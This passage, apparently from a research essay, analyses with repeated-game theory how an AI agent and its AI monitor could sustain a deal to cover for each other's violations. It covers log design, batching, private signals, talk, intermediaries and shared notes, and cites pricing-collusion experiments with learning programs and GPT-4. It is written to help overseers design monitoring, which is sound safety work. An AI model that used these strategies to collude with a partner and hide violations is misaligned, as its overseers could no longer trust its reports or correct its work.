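This calculation applies to symmetric deals, in which both models make the same choice in every round. With the blurred log, a reopening has to lower each model's payoff by 4/0.1 = 40 to deter a report. Reopenings would happen in four rounds out of ten, so each model would lose an average of 16 per round to the noise, leaving 6 − 16 = −10. A model can always get 0 by reporting, so no symmetric deal exists.

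The discount factor does not appear in the formula. More patient models can be more forgiving, but this doesn't get them above 5. Suppose that after a reopening the models use a random event they can both see to decide whether to end the deal permanently. At δ = 0.9 they have to end it after 22 per cent of reopenings, and at δ = 0.99 after only 2 per cent. But the more patient models lose ten times as much when the deal ends, so the two effects cancel out.

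False alarms matter more than the formula might suggest. A log with p = 1 and p′ = 0.9 rarely reveals a report, and a report changes the probability of a reopening by the same 0.1 as in the blurred log. But this log supports a deal worth the full 6 for any δ above about 0.87, because a reopening never occurs unless someone has reported. The models can therefore threaten an enormous punishment and never have to carry it out as long as neither reports.

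An overseer can therefore weaken the deal by adding false alarms. If it also reopened, at random, a third of the rounds that would otherwise have left a clean line in the sharp log, p would fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and p′ from 0.5 to 0.33. The threshold for δ would then reach 1, making symmetric deals impossible. The calculation holds b and c fixed, so the effect comes entirely from making each colluder less sure of what the other did, and the overseer doesn't need to catch or penalise anything.

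### Finding every deal that a record can support

The deals considered so far all have one simple form, and the models might find a cleverer one. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti developed a method for checking every deal in which the players' choices depend only on the public record. Wolitzky describes the method as extending dynamic programming, which solves a long problem one step at a time, to games.

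Any such deal specifies what each model does this round and promises it future payoffs that depend on the line the log records. The promised payoffs must give each model an incentive to do its part now. They must also come from a deal that is itself an equilibrium, because otherwise the models would not keep the promise.

The second condition looks circular, since finding the equilibrium payoffs requires already knowing them. The method avoids this by starting with every payoff that the game allows and treating each one as a promise that the models could make. It keeps only the payoffs that the models could achieve with those promises, then repeats the step with the remaining payoffs as the promises. The payoffs that survive every pass are exactly the ones that some equilibrium delivers.

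For symmetric deals, the best achievable payoff can be calculated by hand. With δ = 0.9 and payoffs averaged per round, the current round has a weight of 0.1 and the future a weight of 0.9. The highest conceivable payoff is 6. With the sharp log, covering now contributes 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and the expected punishment subtracts 0.1. If the best available promised future payoff is w, the best achievable payoff is therefore 0.5 + 0.9w. Repeating this calculation from w = 6 gives 5.9, 5.81 and 5.73, and the values converge to 5, which matches the formula.

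With the blurred log, the first pass lowers the best payoff from 6 to 4.4. To deter a report, the models would have to threaten to cut their future average by 4.44, but by the second pass they have only 4.4 to lose. So they can no longer sustain covering, and the later passes reduce the best payoff to 0.

The method also shows that in the best symmetric deals, the models can either continue with the best deal or switch to the worst after each line, without finely graded punishments. Wolitzky also reports a result that Kandori proved in 1992. If the models can randomise together, a noisier version of a public signal can't support any payoffs that the clearer signal doesn't, so a noisier log never helps the colluders in this setting.

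### Records that show who is to blame

With the sharp log, each model loses a sixth of what it could get to noise, because the log doesn't show which model reported. A report by either A or B lowers the chance of a clean line from 0.9 to 0.5. The models can therefore only punish both, which destroys value.

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin 2008, first published in 1994) shows when patient players can avoid this loss. It extends the folk theorem for perfect observation to noisy public signals. The main condition is that no departure by one player produces the same pattern of signals as a departure by another. When each player has two choices, this requires at least three distinguishable signals, but the one-line log has two.

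Suppose the overseer instead keeps a separate line for each reviewer. A's line is clean with probability 0.9 if A covered and 0.5 if A reported, and the same goes for B's. If the models could pay each other, they could agree that each pays the other 10 whenever its own line records a reopening. Reporting would raise a model's chance of paying by 0.4, at an expected cost of 4, which cancels out the gain from reporting. Innocent reopenings would still force payments, but each model would receive as often as it paid, so both would average the full 6. Refusing to pay would end the deal, so a model would pay as long as the deal's future was worth more than 10.

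Models that can't pay each other can use future favours instead. They might plan for only one of them to cover in one round in ten, and take turns being the one who loses by covering alone. Each would then average 5.7. When A's line records a reopening, A takes over one of B's turns to cover alone, so A loses 14 and B gains 14. This threat is strong enough if the turn comes soon, and carrying it out doesn't reduce their combined payoff. More patient models could set aside fewer rounds and get closer to 6.

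The overseer has good reason to record who did what, since it can't correct a bad reviewer without knowing which one it was. But if the models can read those records, the records also help them keep their deal. The overseer can record everything but show the models less of it, since the theorem depends on what the colluders see. It loses nothing by keeping the detailed version to itself.

The folk theorem still describes the limit as δ approaches 1 with the signals held fixed. If the log barely distinguishes A's reports from B's, the models need very large rewards and punishments and may have to be far more patient than any real pair would be.

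### A limit on any deal

An overseer would like to know whether a particular record, combined with a particular amount of patience, is enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, found a limit that covers every equilibrium, including those of games with private signals:

gain from deviating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. Sugaya and Wolitzky use a standard statistical measure called the χ²-divergence. For each possible signal, take its probability when a model keeps to the deal, subtract its probability when the model deviates, square the difference, and divide by the probability under the deal. Then add up the results. When the other model is covering, the two logs give

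- sharp: (0.9 − 0.5)²/0.9 + (0.1 − 0.5)²/0.1 ≈ 1.78
- blurred: (0.6 − 0.5)²/0.6 + (0.4 − 0.5)²/0.4 ≈ 0.042

By this measure, the sharp log is about 43 times as informative. Most of its 1.78 comes from the reopenings, which are rare when both models cover, so frequent reopenings are strong evidence that the models are not both covering.

A signal can influence a model only if the model's future payoffs vary with it. In a single round, the expected future loss from a deviation can't exceed the square root of the product of detectability and the variance of future payoffs. Under the earlier threat, the models with the sharp log faced a loss of 10 with probability 0.1, which has a variance of 9. Detectability was 1.78, so the limit is √(1.78 × 9) = 4, exactly the gain from reporting. With the blurred log, they faced a loss of 40 with probability 0.4, which has a variance of 384, so the same incentive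 requires over 40 times as much variance.

The full formula applies this reasoning to the whole length of the deal. It uses the variance of the models' payoffs from round to round, giving more weight to earlier rounds. A deal that paid them exactly 6 in every round would have no variance and could not hold. Every signal that might trigger a punishment sometimes appears when nobody has deviated, so the models have to carry out their punishments now and then. The formula excludes perfect observation, which is the exception.

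The square root means that extra patience helps less than one might expect. *Lecture 8* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains why, using a deal in which the players count signals over many rounds before they reward or punish. At δ = 0.99 they can usefully review about 100 rounds at a time, which puts a large reward at stake. But the count over 100 rounds varies a lot by chance, so a single act rarely changes whether it passes the threshold. When a review covers four times as many rounds, each act is about half as likely to decide the result.

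We can apply the formula to deals in the mutual review game in which the models always make the same choice and both cover in a share x of rounds. A model that always reported instead would gain 4x on average. With the sharp log, the detectability of this deviation is 1.78x, and the payoff variance is 36x(1 − x). Substituting these values into the formula and solving for x gives the largest share of rounds in which the models could cover for each other.

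| δ | Sharp log | Blurred log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 99.7% | 89% |

The models may fall well short of these ceilings. If both models see each line of the log as it appears, symmetric deals fail at δ = 0.5 with the sharp log, since δ is below 0.67, and at every δ with the blurred log. The ceilings are higher because they also allow arrangements in which the models learn about the log late, or in which a trusted go-between reads it and tells each model what to do.

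A ceiling of zero is useful to an overseer because it holds however the models share their information. The overseer knows which rounds contained reports, so it can estimate p and p′ from its own records. It can also partly control δ by choosing how long two models work together. At δ = 0.9, the blurred log rules out any deal of this kind. A pair with the blurred log would need a δ of about 0.997 to face the same ceiling as a pair with the sharp log at δ = 0.9. That means expecting to meet for almost 400 rounds rather than roughly 10.

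The inference has weak points, though. Detectability must include everything the models see, and one model might learn about the other from something the overseer has not considered. The calculation also needs the ratio of the gain from cover to the loss from providing it, which nobody has measured for AI models. The inference applies only to bargains, so it leaves out a monitor that covers for the agent because it shares the agent's goal.

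A high ceiling is weaker evidence than a low one, because even the partial converse that Sugaya and Wolitzky prove shows only that a lasting deal exists. They prove that if the signals are public and separate the players' actions, and detectability is large enough compared with 1 − δ, patient players can sustain nearly any payoffs better than those of the single round.

### Feedback that arrives late or in batches

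Pearce and colleagues showed that under imperfect observation, faster information can make it harder for players to cooperate, even though greater patience helps them. Under perfect observation, becoming more patient, acting more often and receiving information sooner all have the same effect.

Suppose the overseer releases the sharp log two lines at a time, and the models punish only if both lines record a reopening. A report then matters only if the other line is also bad, which happens one time in ten, so the threat has to be ten times as large, or about 100. But two innocent reopenings in the same batch are a tenth as likely as one. The expected loss from false alarms is therefore still 1, but the models incur it once per batch instead of once per round, so their average payoff rises from 5 to about 5.5. This requires δ to be above roughly 0.95, because otherwise the punishment they have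 to threaten exceeds the value of the deal's whole future.

Batching the blurred log can make a deal possible where none existed. When the log is released in batches of four, the models lose about 16 per batch, or 4 per round, and are left with an average of about 2. The models have to be very patient, with a δ of around 0.997, though a more refined rule for when to punish might work with a lower δ.

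The deal depends on the models not seeing the log until the batch ends. If they saw the first line of a two-line batch before playing the second round, and that line was clean, they would know that no punishment could follow, and both would report in the second round. While the log is withheld, neither can be sure of this, so both keep covering until the end of the batch.

More frequent reviews bring the next round closer, which raises δ, but each round then contains less information. In Wolitzky's account of the 1991 paper, the outcome depends on whether the rare event the models see is bad news or good news. If it is bad news, such as a reopening that becomes more frequent after a report, a deal can survive however short the rounds become. In the mutual review game, if a report makes reopenings five times as frequent, the best symmetric deal again approaches 5. If the rare event is good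 news, such as a commendation that becomes more frequent when both cover, symmetric deals collapse as the rounds get shorter. Most rounds contain no news, so the absence of a commendation in a very short round is too weak a signal to justify a punishment.

Symmetric deals also collapse when the models see only a continuous measure with normally distributed noise, such as a fluctuating average of cases reopened. Sannikov and Skrzypacz found a similar result in 2007 for two firms that see a noisy price and adjust their output very often. In their model, even asymmetric deals fail if the firms' choices depend only on the public record, because the firms can't tell from the price which of them overproduced. Rahman showed in 2014 that collusion becomes possible again if the firms get their feedback after a delay.

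How much the colluders gain from delayed feedback depends on whether the record shows who deviated. *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) compares players who see every signal with players whose signals go only to a mediator. When signals identify the deviator, patient players gain little from withholding feedback, because pooling signals makes detection more precise but requires larger punishments, and the two effects almost cancel out. When signals don't identify the deviator, as in the one-line log, the gains can be large.

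An overseer that hides attribution from the models must therefore also be careful about when it releases information. Weekly summaries of reopened cases could support a better deal for a patient pair than the same log released line by line, even though summaries give the models less information. Withholding the log permanently would avoid that problem and leave each model to judge the other from whatever it happened to see.

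## What changes when each model sees only its own signals?

Two colluding models can use a shared log as a common reference. When it records a reopened case, each model can infer that the other has read the same line and is about to stop covering. Without the log, each model sees only what happened to its own work. If one of model A's violations comes to light, A may wrongly attribute the exposure to model B, and B can't detect that A has done so.

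Economists have long studied this problem through secret price cuts. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that a cartel's main difficulty is finding out who has broken the agreement. A firm that secretly offers a discount takes customers from its rivals. The rivals see only that some customers have left, which also happens for innocent reasons, so each firm has to decide how large a loss to attribute to chance. Repeated discounts are harder to hide. If rivals have a 1 per cent chance of hearing about each discount, they have about a 63 per cent chance of hearing about at least one in 100. Stigler also predicted that cartels would do best against governments that open sealed bids in public, because every member can then see what the others bid.

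Stigler assumed that firms would respond once they inferred that a rival was cheating, but later theorists found it surprisingly hard to explain why they would. In *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Kandori (2001) attributes the difficulty to the players having no information in common.

### Why a model would ignore a bad signal

Wolitzky illustrates the problem with a two-round game. In the first round, each model covers or reports. Both get 2 if both cover and 0 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. The second round stands for the rest of their relationship. Each model chooses "good" or "bad". They get 3 each if both choose good, 1 each if both choose bad, and 0 if their choices differ.

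Under perfect observation, the models can agree to cover in the first round, then choose good in the second if both covered and bad otherwise. A model that breaks this deal gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second, so the deal holds.

Suppose each model gets a private signal of what the other did, which is right 99 per cent of the time. The two signals are independent given the actions, so once both actions are known, A's signal doesn't help predict B's. If A covers and then sees a signal that B reported, it attributes the signal to noise, because it expected B to cover as B's best choice under the deal. B's signal is still 99 per cent likely to show that A covered, in which case B will choose good. Choosing good is therefore worth 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 to A and choosing bad only 0.01, so A ignores its signal. B can work this out in advance, so it reports in the first round and expects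 no punishment.

More accurate signals don't save the deal unless they are perfect. Even if a signal were wrong only once in a million rounds, A would still think a signal of betrayal was more likely to be noise, because betrayal has zero probability in equilibrium. Wolitzky proves that when signals are independent, both models report in the first round of every strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each player would do worse by choosing anything else.

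Matsushima proved a more general result in *On the theory of repeated games with private information. I* (1991). Suppose a single round of a game has only one equilibrium, and nobody randomises in it, as in the mutual review game. Then, under four assumptions, the only equilibrium of the repeated game is to play the single-round equilibrium forever. The first two assumptions are that signals are independent given the actions and that every signal is possible whatever the players do. The other two are that players don't randomise and that they ignore irrelevant information, meaning that a player behaves the same way after any two histories that lead to the same beliefs about what the other has done and seen.

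The proof starts with the first round. A player learns nothing new about the other player from its first signal. It already knew what the other did from the other's strategy, and it can't infer what the other saw because the signals are independent. The player therefore ignores the signal. First-round choices then have no later consequences, so both players do what is best for them in that round alone. The same argument then applies to the second round, and so on.

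This result would be excellent for an overseer if its assumptions held. The overseer has some control over whether the signals are independent. If each model learns about the other only from separate audits of its own work, the signals may be close to independent, but a single incident that exposes both models' violations would correlate the signals. The assumptions about how players behave are harder to enforce, and theorists have constructed deals that violate these assumptions, so the result doesn't apply to them.

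### Randomising, and copies of the same log

If there was a real chance that the other model would report, a bad signal is evidence that it did. Sekiguchi (1997) and Bhaskar and Obara (2002) used this idea to construct deals in which the players randomise. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) describes a version in which each player begins by choosing at random between grim trigger and never cooperating.

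Suppose B reports from the start with probability 0.1, and A's signal is right 90 per cent of the time. After a bad signal, the probability that B reported is

(0.1 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

A now has good reason to stop covering. But B will randomise only if it expects to do equally well under both of its plans, which usually means that A must randomise too, in the right proportions. Patience can also be a problem, because a very patient model has so much to lose if the deal ends that it may prefer to keep covering after one bad signal. Theorists get around this by splitting the relationship into several interleaved games, such as one played in rounds 1, 11 and 21 and another in rounds 2, 12 and 22. This makes the next round of each game count for less. Wolitzky describes these constructions as delicate and difficult to generalise.

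No individual model has to randomise, however. Aoyagi and colleagues note that when players meet at random, a population in which some always defect creates the same uncertainty. So if an overseer adds a few honest monitors to a pool of colluding ones, they report violations but also give the colluders a reason to take bad signals seriously, which could make the colluders' threats credible.

Collusion can also survive when the models' signals are so strongly correlated that they are almost public. Suppose each model has its own copy of the log, and the copies nearly always agree. If A's copy records a reopening, B's probably does too, so A expects B to start reporting and does best to report as well. Mailath and Morris showed, roughly, that a deal based on a public log survives small differences between the copies if each model strictly prefers to do its part and the strategies depend only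 on a fixed number of recent rounds. The second condition rules out grim trigger. An overseer would therefore gain little by giving the two models slightly different versions of one log. Signals with independent errors would disrupt collusion much more, even if each signal were more accurate.

### A deal that doesn't depend on beliefs

The most powerful solution is a belief-free equilibrium, in which neither model has to guess what the other has seen. Each model behaves so that the other is always indifferent between its two choices. Piccione, and Ely and Välimäki, published the first of these constructions in 2002.

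In Wolitzky's version, each model is in one of two states. In the good state it covers, and after a bad signal it moves to the bad state with probability k. In the bad state it reports, and after a good signal it moves back with some probability, which is also k in the mutual review game.

With near-perfect signals, a model averages almost 6 per round while the other is in the good state and almost 0 while the other is in the bad state. At δ = 0.9, an extra 6 in every round from the next one onwards is worth 54 today. Reporting gains a model 4 now, so it is indifferent if a bad signal costs it 4 on average:

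k × 54 = 4, which gives k ≈ 0.074.

A model therefore needs to withdraw cover after only about 7.4 per cent of bad signals, or one in 13 or 14. The same number works in the bad state. A model that covers while the other is reporting loses 4, but gains a 7.4 per cent chance of winning back 54. In general symbols,

k = c(1 − δ)/((b − c)δ).

This is at most 1 when δ ≥ c/b, which is 0.4 in the example. The deal can therefore hold under near-perfect private signals with nearly the same patience as it needs under perfect observation.

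The deal also works when signals are quite noisy. If each signal is wrong with probability e, the rate at δ = 0.9 becomes k = 0.4/(0.9(6 − 20e)), and each model averages 6 − 4e/(1 − 2e) per round. With e = 0.1, the models withdraw cover after 11 per cent of bad signals and average 5.5. The deal stops working when e reaches about 0.28, because k would then have to exceed 1.

Suppose each model sees a private version of the sharp log's signal, which is clean with probability 0.9 if the other model covered and 0.5 if it reported. A reporting model then looks innocent half the time, so the other often forgives it by mistake. The average payoff is 5 in both states, so the bad state is no longer a punishment and the simple scheme fails for any δ. But *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Matsushima, 2004) proves the folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma with independent signals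 of any accuracy. Sufficiently patient players can still cooperate by pooling signals over many rounds before they judge each other.

Hörner and Olszewski extended belief-free methods to other games in 2006. Sugaya (2011) proved a folk theorem for private signals that holds for almost all games and signals, with any number of players, if each player has enough distinguishable signals. The players don't need to talk or share a random device. Similar strategies can also help when the log is public. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, found that players sometimes do better if they also consider their own past actions, which the log doesn't show. Models that collude this way may exceed the limits that apply when both respond only to the log.

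Private observation therefore doesn't rule out collusion between patient models, but it is much less clear that anyone would play these strategies. In a belief-free equilibrium, a model responds to signals that give it no new information, and it does so only because it is exactly indifferent between covering and reporting. Suppose the amount a model loses by covering varied slightly and privately, from 3.99 in one round to 4.01 in the next. An indifferent model would cover when the loss was slightly smaller and report when it was slightly larger. Its choice would no longer depend on the last signal, so the other model would have no reason to avoid causing a bad one. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris examined this problem in 2008, and Wolitzky says it is still not fully understood. A related weakness is that essentially none of the belief-free equilibria is evolutionarily stable in settings where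 successful strategies spread through a population.

### What people do with private signals

Aoyagi and colleagues tested how much private observation matters to people by having 206 people at New York University play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last (δ = 0.9). In one group, each player saw the other's choices exactly. In the second, players saw noisy signals of both players' choices, each wrong 10 per cent of the time. In the third, each player saw only a noisy signal of the other's choice. Expected payoffs were the same in all three groups.

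These are the shares of choices that were cooperative in the last four games of each session:

| Observation | First round | All rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 65% | 46% |
| Public signals | 73% | 58% |
| Private signals | 61% | 46% |

Cooperation was not significantly lower with private signals than under perfect observation. The first-round cooperation rate was also well above what earlier experiments would predict for a game played only once, so a general willingness to cooperate doesn't fully explain the result.

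People did change their strategies. With noisy signals, whether public or private, the most common cooperative strategies were to keep cooperating after a single bad signal. After cooperation broke down, people were slower to resume it when signals were private than when they were public.

The people in this experiment don't seem to have been playing a belief-free equilibrium. In the simplest such equilibrium, a player looks only at the last signal and has to respond more strongly when signals are noisy. With this experiment's payoffs, a player in that equilibrium would be 37 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a good signal than after a bad one when signals were noisy, and 29 points more likely when they were perfect. But people responded more strongly to perfect signals. Matsushima and Toyama found a similar pattern in 2013 when they varied the noise in private signals.

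According to the argument that private deals unravel, players ignore bad signals and their partners exploit this. In the laboratory, people were lenient about isolated bad signals, but their partners did not exploit this enough to destroy cooperation. An overseer therefore can't rely on private signals to break up a deal unless the models are more opportunistic than these people were. However, the experiment made cooperation fairly easy, since under perfect observation its payoffs require a δ of only about 0.26, compared with 0.4 in the mutual review game.

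### How talk restores a deal

If players can talk, they can turn their private signals into a shared record. In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, Kandori and Matsushima (1998) constructed equilibria in which players voluntarily reveal what they saw, and used them to prove folk theorems. Compte published similar results in the same year. A player has no reason to lie if its own report doesn't affect its future payoffs, and the group can use the other players' reports to work out who deviated. In *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, Awaya and Krishna (2019) point out that the conditions in these two papers require at least three players.

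Awaya and Krishna show how talk can also help a pair cooperate. In their example, each player sees one of two signals, which are equally likely whatever the players do, so neither player's signal reveals anything alone. But the players' signals almost always match if both cooperate, and match only half the time if either defects. Two firms' sales can behave this way, rising and falling together while the firms charge the same price and diverging if one secretly undercuts the other.

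If the players can't talk, cooperation is impossible at any δ, because nothing one player does affects what the other sees. If they can talk, they announce their signals after each round and keep cooperating as long as the announcements match. A player that has cooperated has no reason to lie, because a lie makes a mismatch much more likely. If a player defects, its announcement will fail to match half the time whatever it says, so it can't hide the defection.

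In the mutual review game, this deal requires a δ of at least about 0.57 when signals match almost perfectly. At δ = 0.9, each model averages about 5.1 if signals fail to match in 2 per cent of the rounds in which both models cover. A model that reported once would instead expect about 3.3. The general bound on incentives for noisy signals doesn't exclude this deal, because the bound depends on the combined information in both signals.

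Talk doesn't always help. In Awaya and Krishna's reversed version of the example, signals match when both players defect and are unrelated otherwise, and cooperation is impossible with or without talk. A player that is supposed to cooperate can defect and announce a random signal, and the announcements will look the same as if it had cooperated.

The theory also requires players to notice and use the correlation. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested this with students at the University of Konstanz in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*. Both players saw both signals, as if each had truthfully reported its own. In one group, the signals always matched when the players made the same choice. In the other, the signals were independent. At the experiment's δ of 0.8, full cooperation was an equilibrium with correlated signals, but independent signals supported no cooperative equilibrium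 based on the public record.

Students with correlated signals cooperated no more than students with independent signals, although more than half of them adopted strategies that used the correlation. Most of these strategies ended cooperation permanently at the first mismatch, while students with independent signals were very forgiving. Talk may therefore add less to a deal in practice than in theory, at least among people already inclined to give each other the benefit of the doubt.

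In *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, Spector (2020) found that unverified sales reports can help a cartel even when the true figures become public later. The reports let firms correct an unexpected shift in market shares early, so they have less need for a price war.

### Third parties that supply information

Colluders who can't observe each other well may be able to buy the information. *Endogenous Monitoring in a Partnership Game* (Sanktjohanser, 2020) starts with firms that observe each other too poorly to sustain any collusion, then adds a third party interested only in its own profit. The third party offers to collect signals of what the firms did and announce the result, and it chooses both the precision of the signals and the price. If collecting them is cheap enough, collusion becomes possible, and the third party prefers that outcome because it gets paid. In the equilibria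 that are best for the third party, more patient firms end up with lower payoffs, probably because they have more to gain from a lasting deal and can be charged more.

Real cartels have used intermediaries. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consulting firm, audited the lysine cartel's sales figures, according to *Information exchange in cartels*. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, analyse an intermediary that knows the state of demand and decides how much to disclose. Firms are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high. In the main version of the model, the intermediary does best for the cartel by revealing the exact level of demand when it is low, and revealing only that it is above some level when it is high. Prices are then higher than if the firms could see demand for themselves.

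For two AI models, the third party could be another system that sees both sets of verdicts, such as a model that summarises reviews or manages a shared memory. It would need some reason to help, as a bribed monitor would. The overseer might also accidentally give both models the information that Sanktjohanser's firms have to buy, by sharing accurate statistics on how often each reviewer reports violations.

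### Why colluders may want to know less

An overseer cannot assume that less information always makes collusion harder. Several cartels have deliberately limited what their members knew about each other. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes how firms in the graphite cartel passed around a calculator and secretly added their own sales, so that everyone learned the total but not the individual figures. Members of the plasterboard and copper tube cartels sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only aggregates.

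Information can help a cartel detect cheating and adjust its prices to market conditions, but it can also show a member when cheating would be most profitable. Sugaya and Wolitzky give conditions under which only this last effect remains. In their model, each firm has a home market, knows for certain if a rival enters it, and needs no information from other markets to set its own price. More information about rivals then only helps a firm choose where to undercut them, so firms have to be more patient to sustain collusion.

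A variation on the mutual review game shows the same effect. Suppose both models lose 1 by covering in half the rounds and 7 in the other half, so the average loss is still 4. If they have to choose before learning the loss, they can sustain covering in every round under perfect observation when δ ≥ 0.4. If they know the loss in advance, each can gain 7 by reporting in a high-loss round, and the threshold rises to about 0.54. At δ = 0.5, models that know the loss can cover for each other only in the low-loss rounds, and their average payoff falls from 6 to 4.5.

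Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner's *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* describes a bidding ring that used secrecy in a similar way. When the ring feared that a member might defect, it hid the chosen winner's bid from the members who were supposed to lose, so a member who wanted to win the contract anyway couldn't be sure of bidding just below the winner's bid.

Kandori's result that a noisier public signal never helps colluders does not carry over to private signals. Players can agree to ignore part of a public signal, but nobody can make a player ignore something it alone knows. A lack of communication is therefore weak evidence of innocence. Wolitzky told MIT News that firms accused of price-fixing defend themselves by saying they shared little information. An overseer that found few messages between two models would be wrong to clear them on that basis.

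### What to withhold from the pair

The overseer has good reason to withhold information about what the other model did, because colluders who can't tell whether they have been betrayed have trouble punishing betrayal. Withholding information about what reporting is worth may help them collude, because it hides the rounds in which reporting would be most rewarding. The privacy results don't overturn this advice, because they assume in the main economic model that firms already detect entry into their home markets with certainty, whereas two AI models that can't see each other's verdicts couldn't be certain of detecting betrayal.

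The monitor's verdict on the agent's work is the most useful thing to withhold from the agent, because it reveals whether the monitor covered for it. But the agent needs to know about its mistakes to fix them. The overseer could pass on the correction without revealing whether it came from the monitor, an audit or a user's complaint. The agent then couldn't question the reviewer who understood the problem, and would sometimes repeat a mistake while waiting for the correction. Since batches of delayed feedback can help a patient pair collude, the safest time to release the full record is after the two models have stopped working together.

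The monitor's verdicts can't realistically be kept completely secret. An agent whose task suddenly stops learns something about the verdict, and by Stigler's arithmetic, an agent with a 1 per cent chance of learning about each report will probably learn about at least one out of 100. In theory, making verdicts hard to discover would not be enough to prevent collusion either. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004) proved a folk theorem for players who must pay to observe each other, and it holds however high the cost.

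Shared logs help honest monitors treat similar cases consistently. An overseer could preserve some of this benefit by giving each monitor a separate sample of old cases that involved other models. The samples would reveal little about the current partner, and a monitor that found a surprise in its own sample couldn't infer that its partner had found one too. But a monitor that never sees its partner's recent history will miss violations that are visible only as a pattern across several tasks. The overseer has to either look for those patterns itself or give that history to a monitor the agent doesn't review.

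Direct channels between the two models are the hardest to give up, because a monitor sometimes needs to ask why an agent took an unusual step. Without an answer, it will flag more innocent work or pass more bad work. In Awaya and Krishna's deal, the players talk after seeing their signals, so open discussion of past cases is particularly risky. A monitor could instead send a specific question about the current case through the overseer, which would pass on the answer and record both. This would slow honest reviews, and some questions would not fit the permitted form. The monitor should still see all of the agent's work, since hiding any of it would make an honest monitor worse at detecting bad work.

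## Do AI models collude in the way the theory describes?

The players in these theories remember past rounds and care about future ones. An instance of an AI model (one running copy working on one task) may do neither. It can start a review with no record of the previous one and stop running once it has given its verdict. Two models can trade favours only if something links one round to the next, and the kind of link determines whether either model can punish the other.

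### What could take the place of the discount factor

The simplest link between rounds is the model's context, the text it reads before acting. If the context includes the history of earlier rounds, the model can see that its partner reported it and punish the partner by no longer covering for it. The context may also make the model patient, for instance by instructing it to maximise long-run profit.

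Losing this record weakens a deal in the same way as impatience. Suppose that in the mutual review game, both models' records survive from one round to the next with probability m, and that the models go back to covering whenever the records are lost. Keeping or breaking the deal then affects payoffs only until the next loss, so the deal holds when 6/(1 − δm) ≥ 10, or δm ≥ 0.4. At δ = 0.9, the records have to survive at least 44 per cent of the gaps between rounds, and if they never survive, the deal fails however patient the models are.

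When many instances share notes, they can punish a model they have never met. If one instance writes that a particular model reports its partners, the others can refuse to cover for it. How much future punishment matters then depends on how long the notes stay in use, even if each pair meets only once. But the instances must be able to recognise the model that the notes describe.

Training can also link rounds. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, and training strengthens those that earn reward. The model doesn't remember past episodes, but each one slightly changes its weights. It can learn to retaliate within an episode if the episode contains several rounds. When there is only one review per episode, the model has no earlier move to retaliate against, so training in principle favours reporting, which earns 4 more whatever the partner does. However, learning algorithms don't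 always find the better action.

Copies of one model may cover for each other without any link between rounds, because models with the same weights tend to make the same choice everywhere. They may do so even if they meet only once and neither can punish the other. Cao and Hu (2026), in *Collusive Pricing Under LLM*, study a pricing version in which two sellers rely on the same pre-trained model and one parameter describes its bias towards high prices.

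### Learning algorithms that raise prices

The richest evidence on whether AI systems collude comes from pricing. In 2020, the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published an experiment in which two simple programs set prices for competing firms. Each program chose one of 15 prices based on both firms' prices in the previous round, so observation was perfect and memory lasted one round.

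The programs used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of each action in each situation. After every round, a program updated the estimate for the action it had just taken:

new Q = 0.85 × old Q + 0.15 × (profit now + 0.95 × best Q in the next situation).

The researchers set the discount factor to 0.95. The programs chose at random at first, then gradually experimented less.

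Researchers measure the result as a profit gain, which is 0 per cent at competitive profits and 100 per cent at monopoly profits. The programs reached about 85 per cent, although nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't communicate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back. The researchers interpreted this as a scheme of reward and punishment.

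Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, then tested the programs in Green and Porter's setting, where firms choose their output and see only the market price. Demand varied at random between two levels. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions and compared the profit gain with three other cases:

| What each program sees | Constant demand | Random demand |
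| --- | --- | --- |
| Both firms' output | 84% | 80% |
| Only the market price | 90% | 76% |

With constant demand, the price reveals the rival's output, so observation is imperfect only in the bottom right cell. Random demand lowered the profit gain by about 4 points when the programs could see output and by about 13 when they couldn't. The researchers attribute the difference, about 9 points, to imperfect observation. Larger swings in demand roughly doubled this effect, but the profit gain was still 72 per cent.

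The programs also started price wars when nobody had cheated, as Green and Porter's theory predicts. They remembered only one round, so they couldn't count how long a price war had lasted. Instead, each round's punishment was a little milder than the last until output returned to its collusive level. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model needs a long memory to carry out a temporary punishment.

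However, these programs are poor stand-ins for current AI models, because they typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach stable behavior and began with no knowledge of markets, rivals or retaliation.

### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) kept the 2020 market but replaced the learning programs with GPT-4. Each run lasted 300 rounds. Before each round, a model read the prices and its own sales and profits for up to the last 100 rounds, along with plans and insights it had written for itself. It had no other memory. The sellers could communicate only through their prices, and the researchers didn't tell them that the rival was a computer.

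The researchers tried two instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first also repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, while the second added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both instructions, and total profits came close to those of a monopolist with the first. The main findings also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

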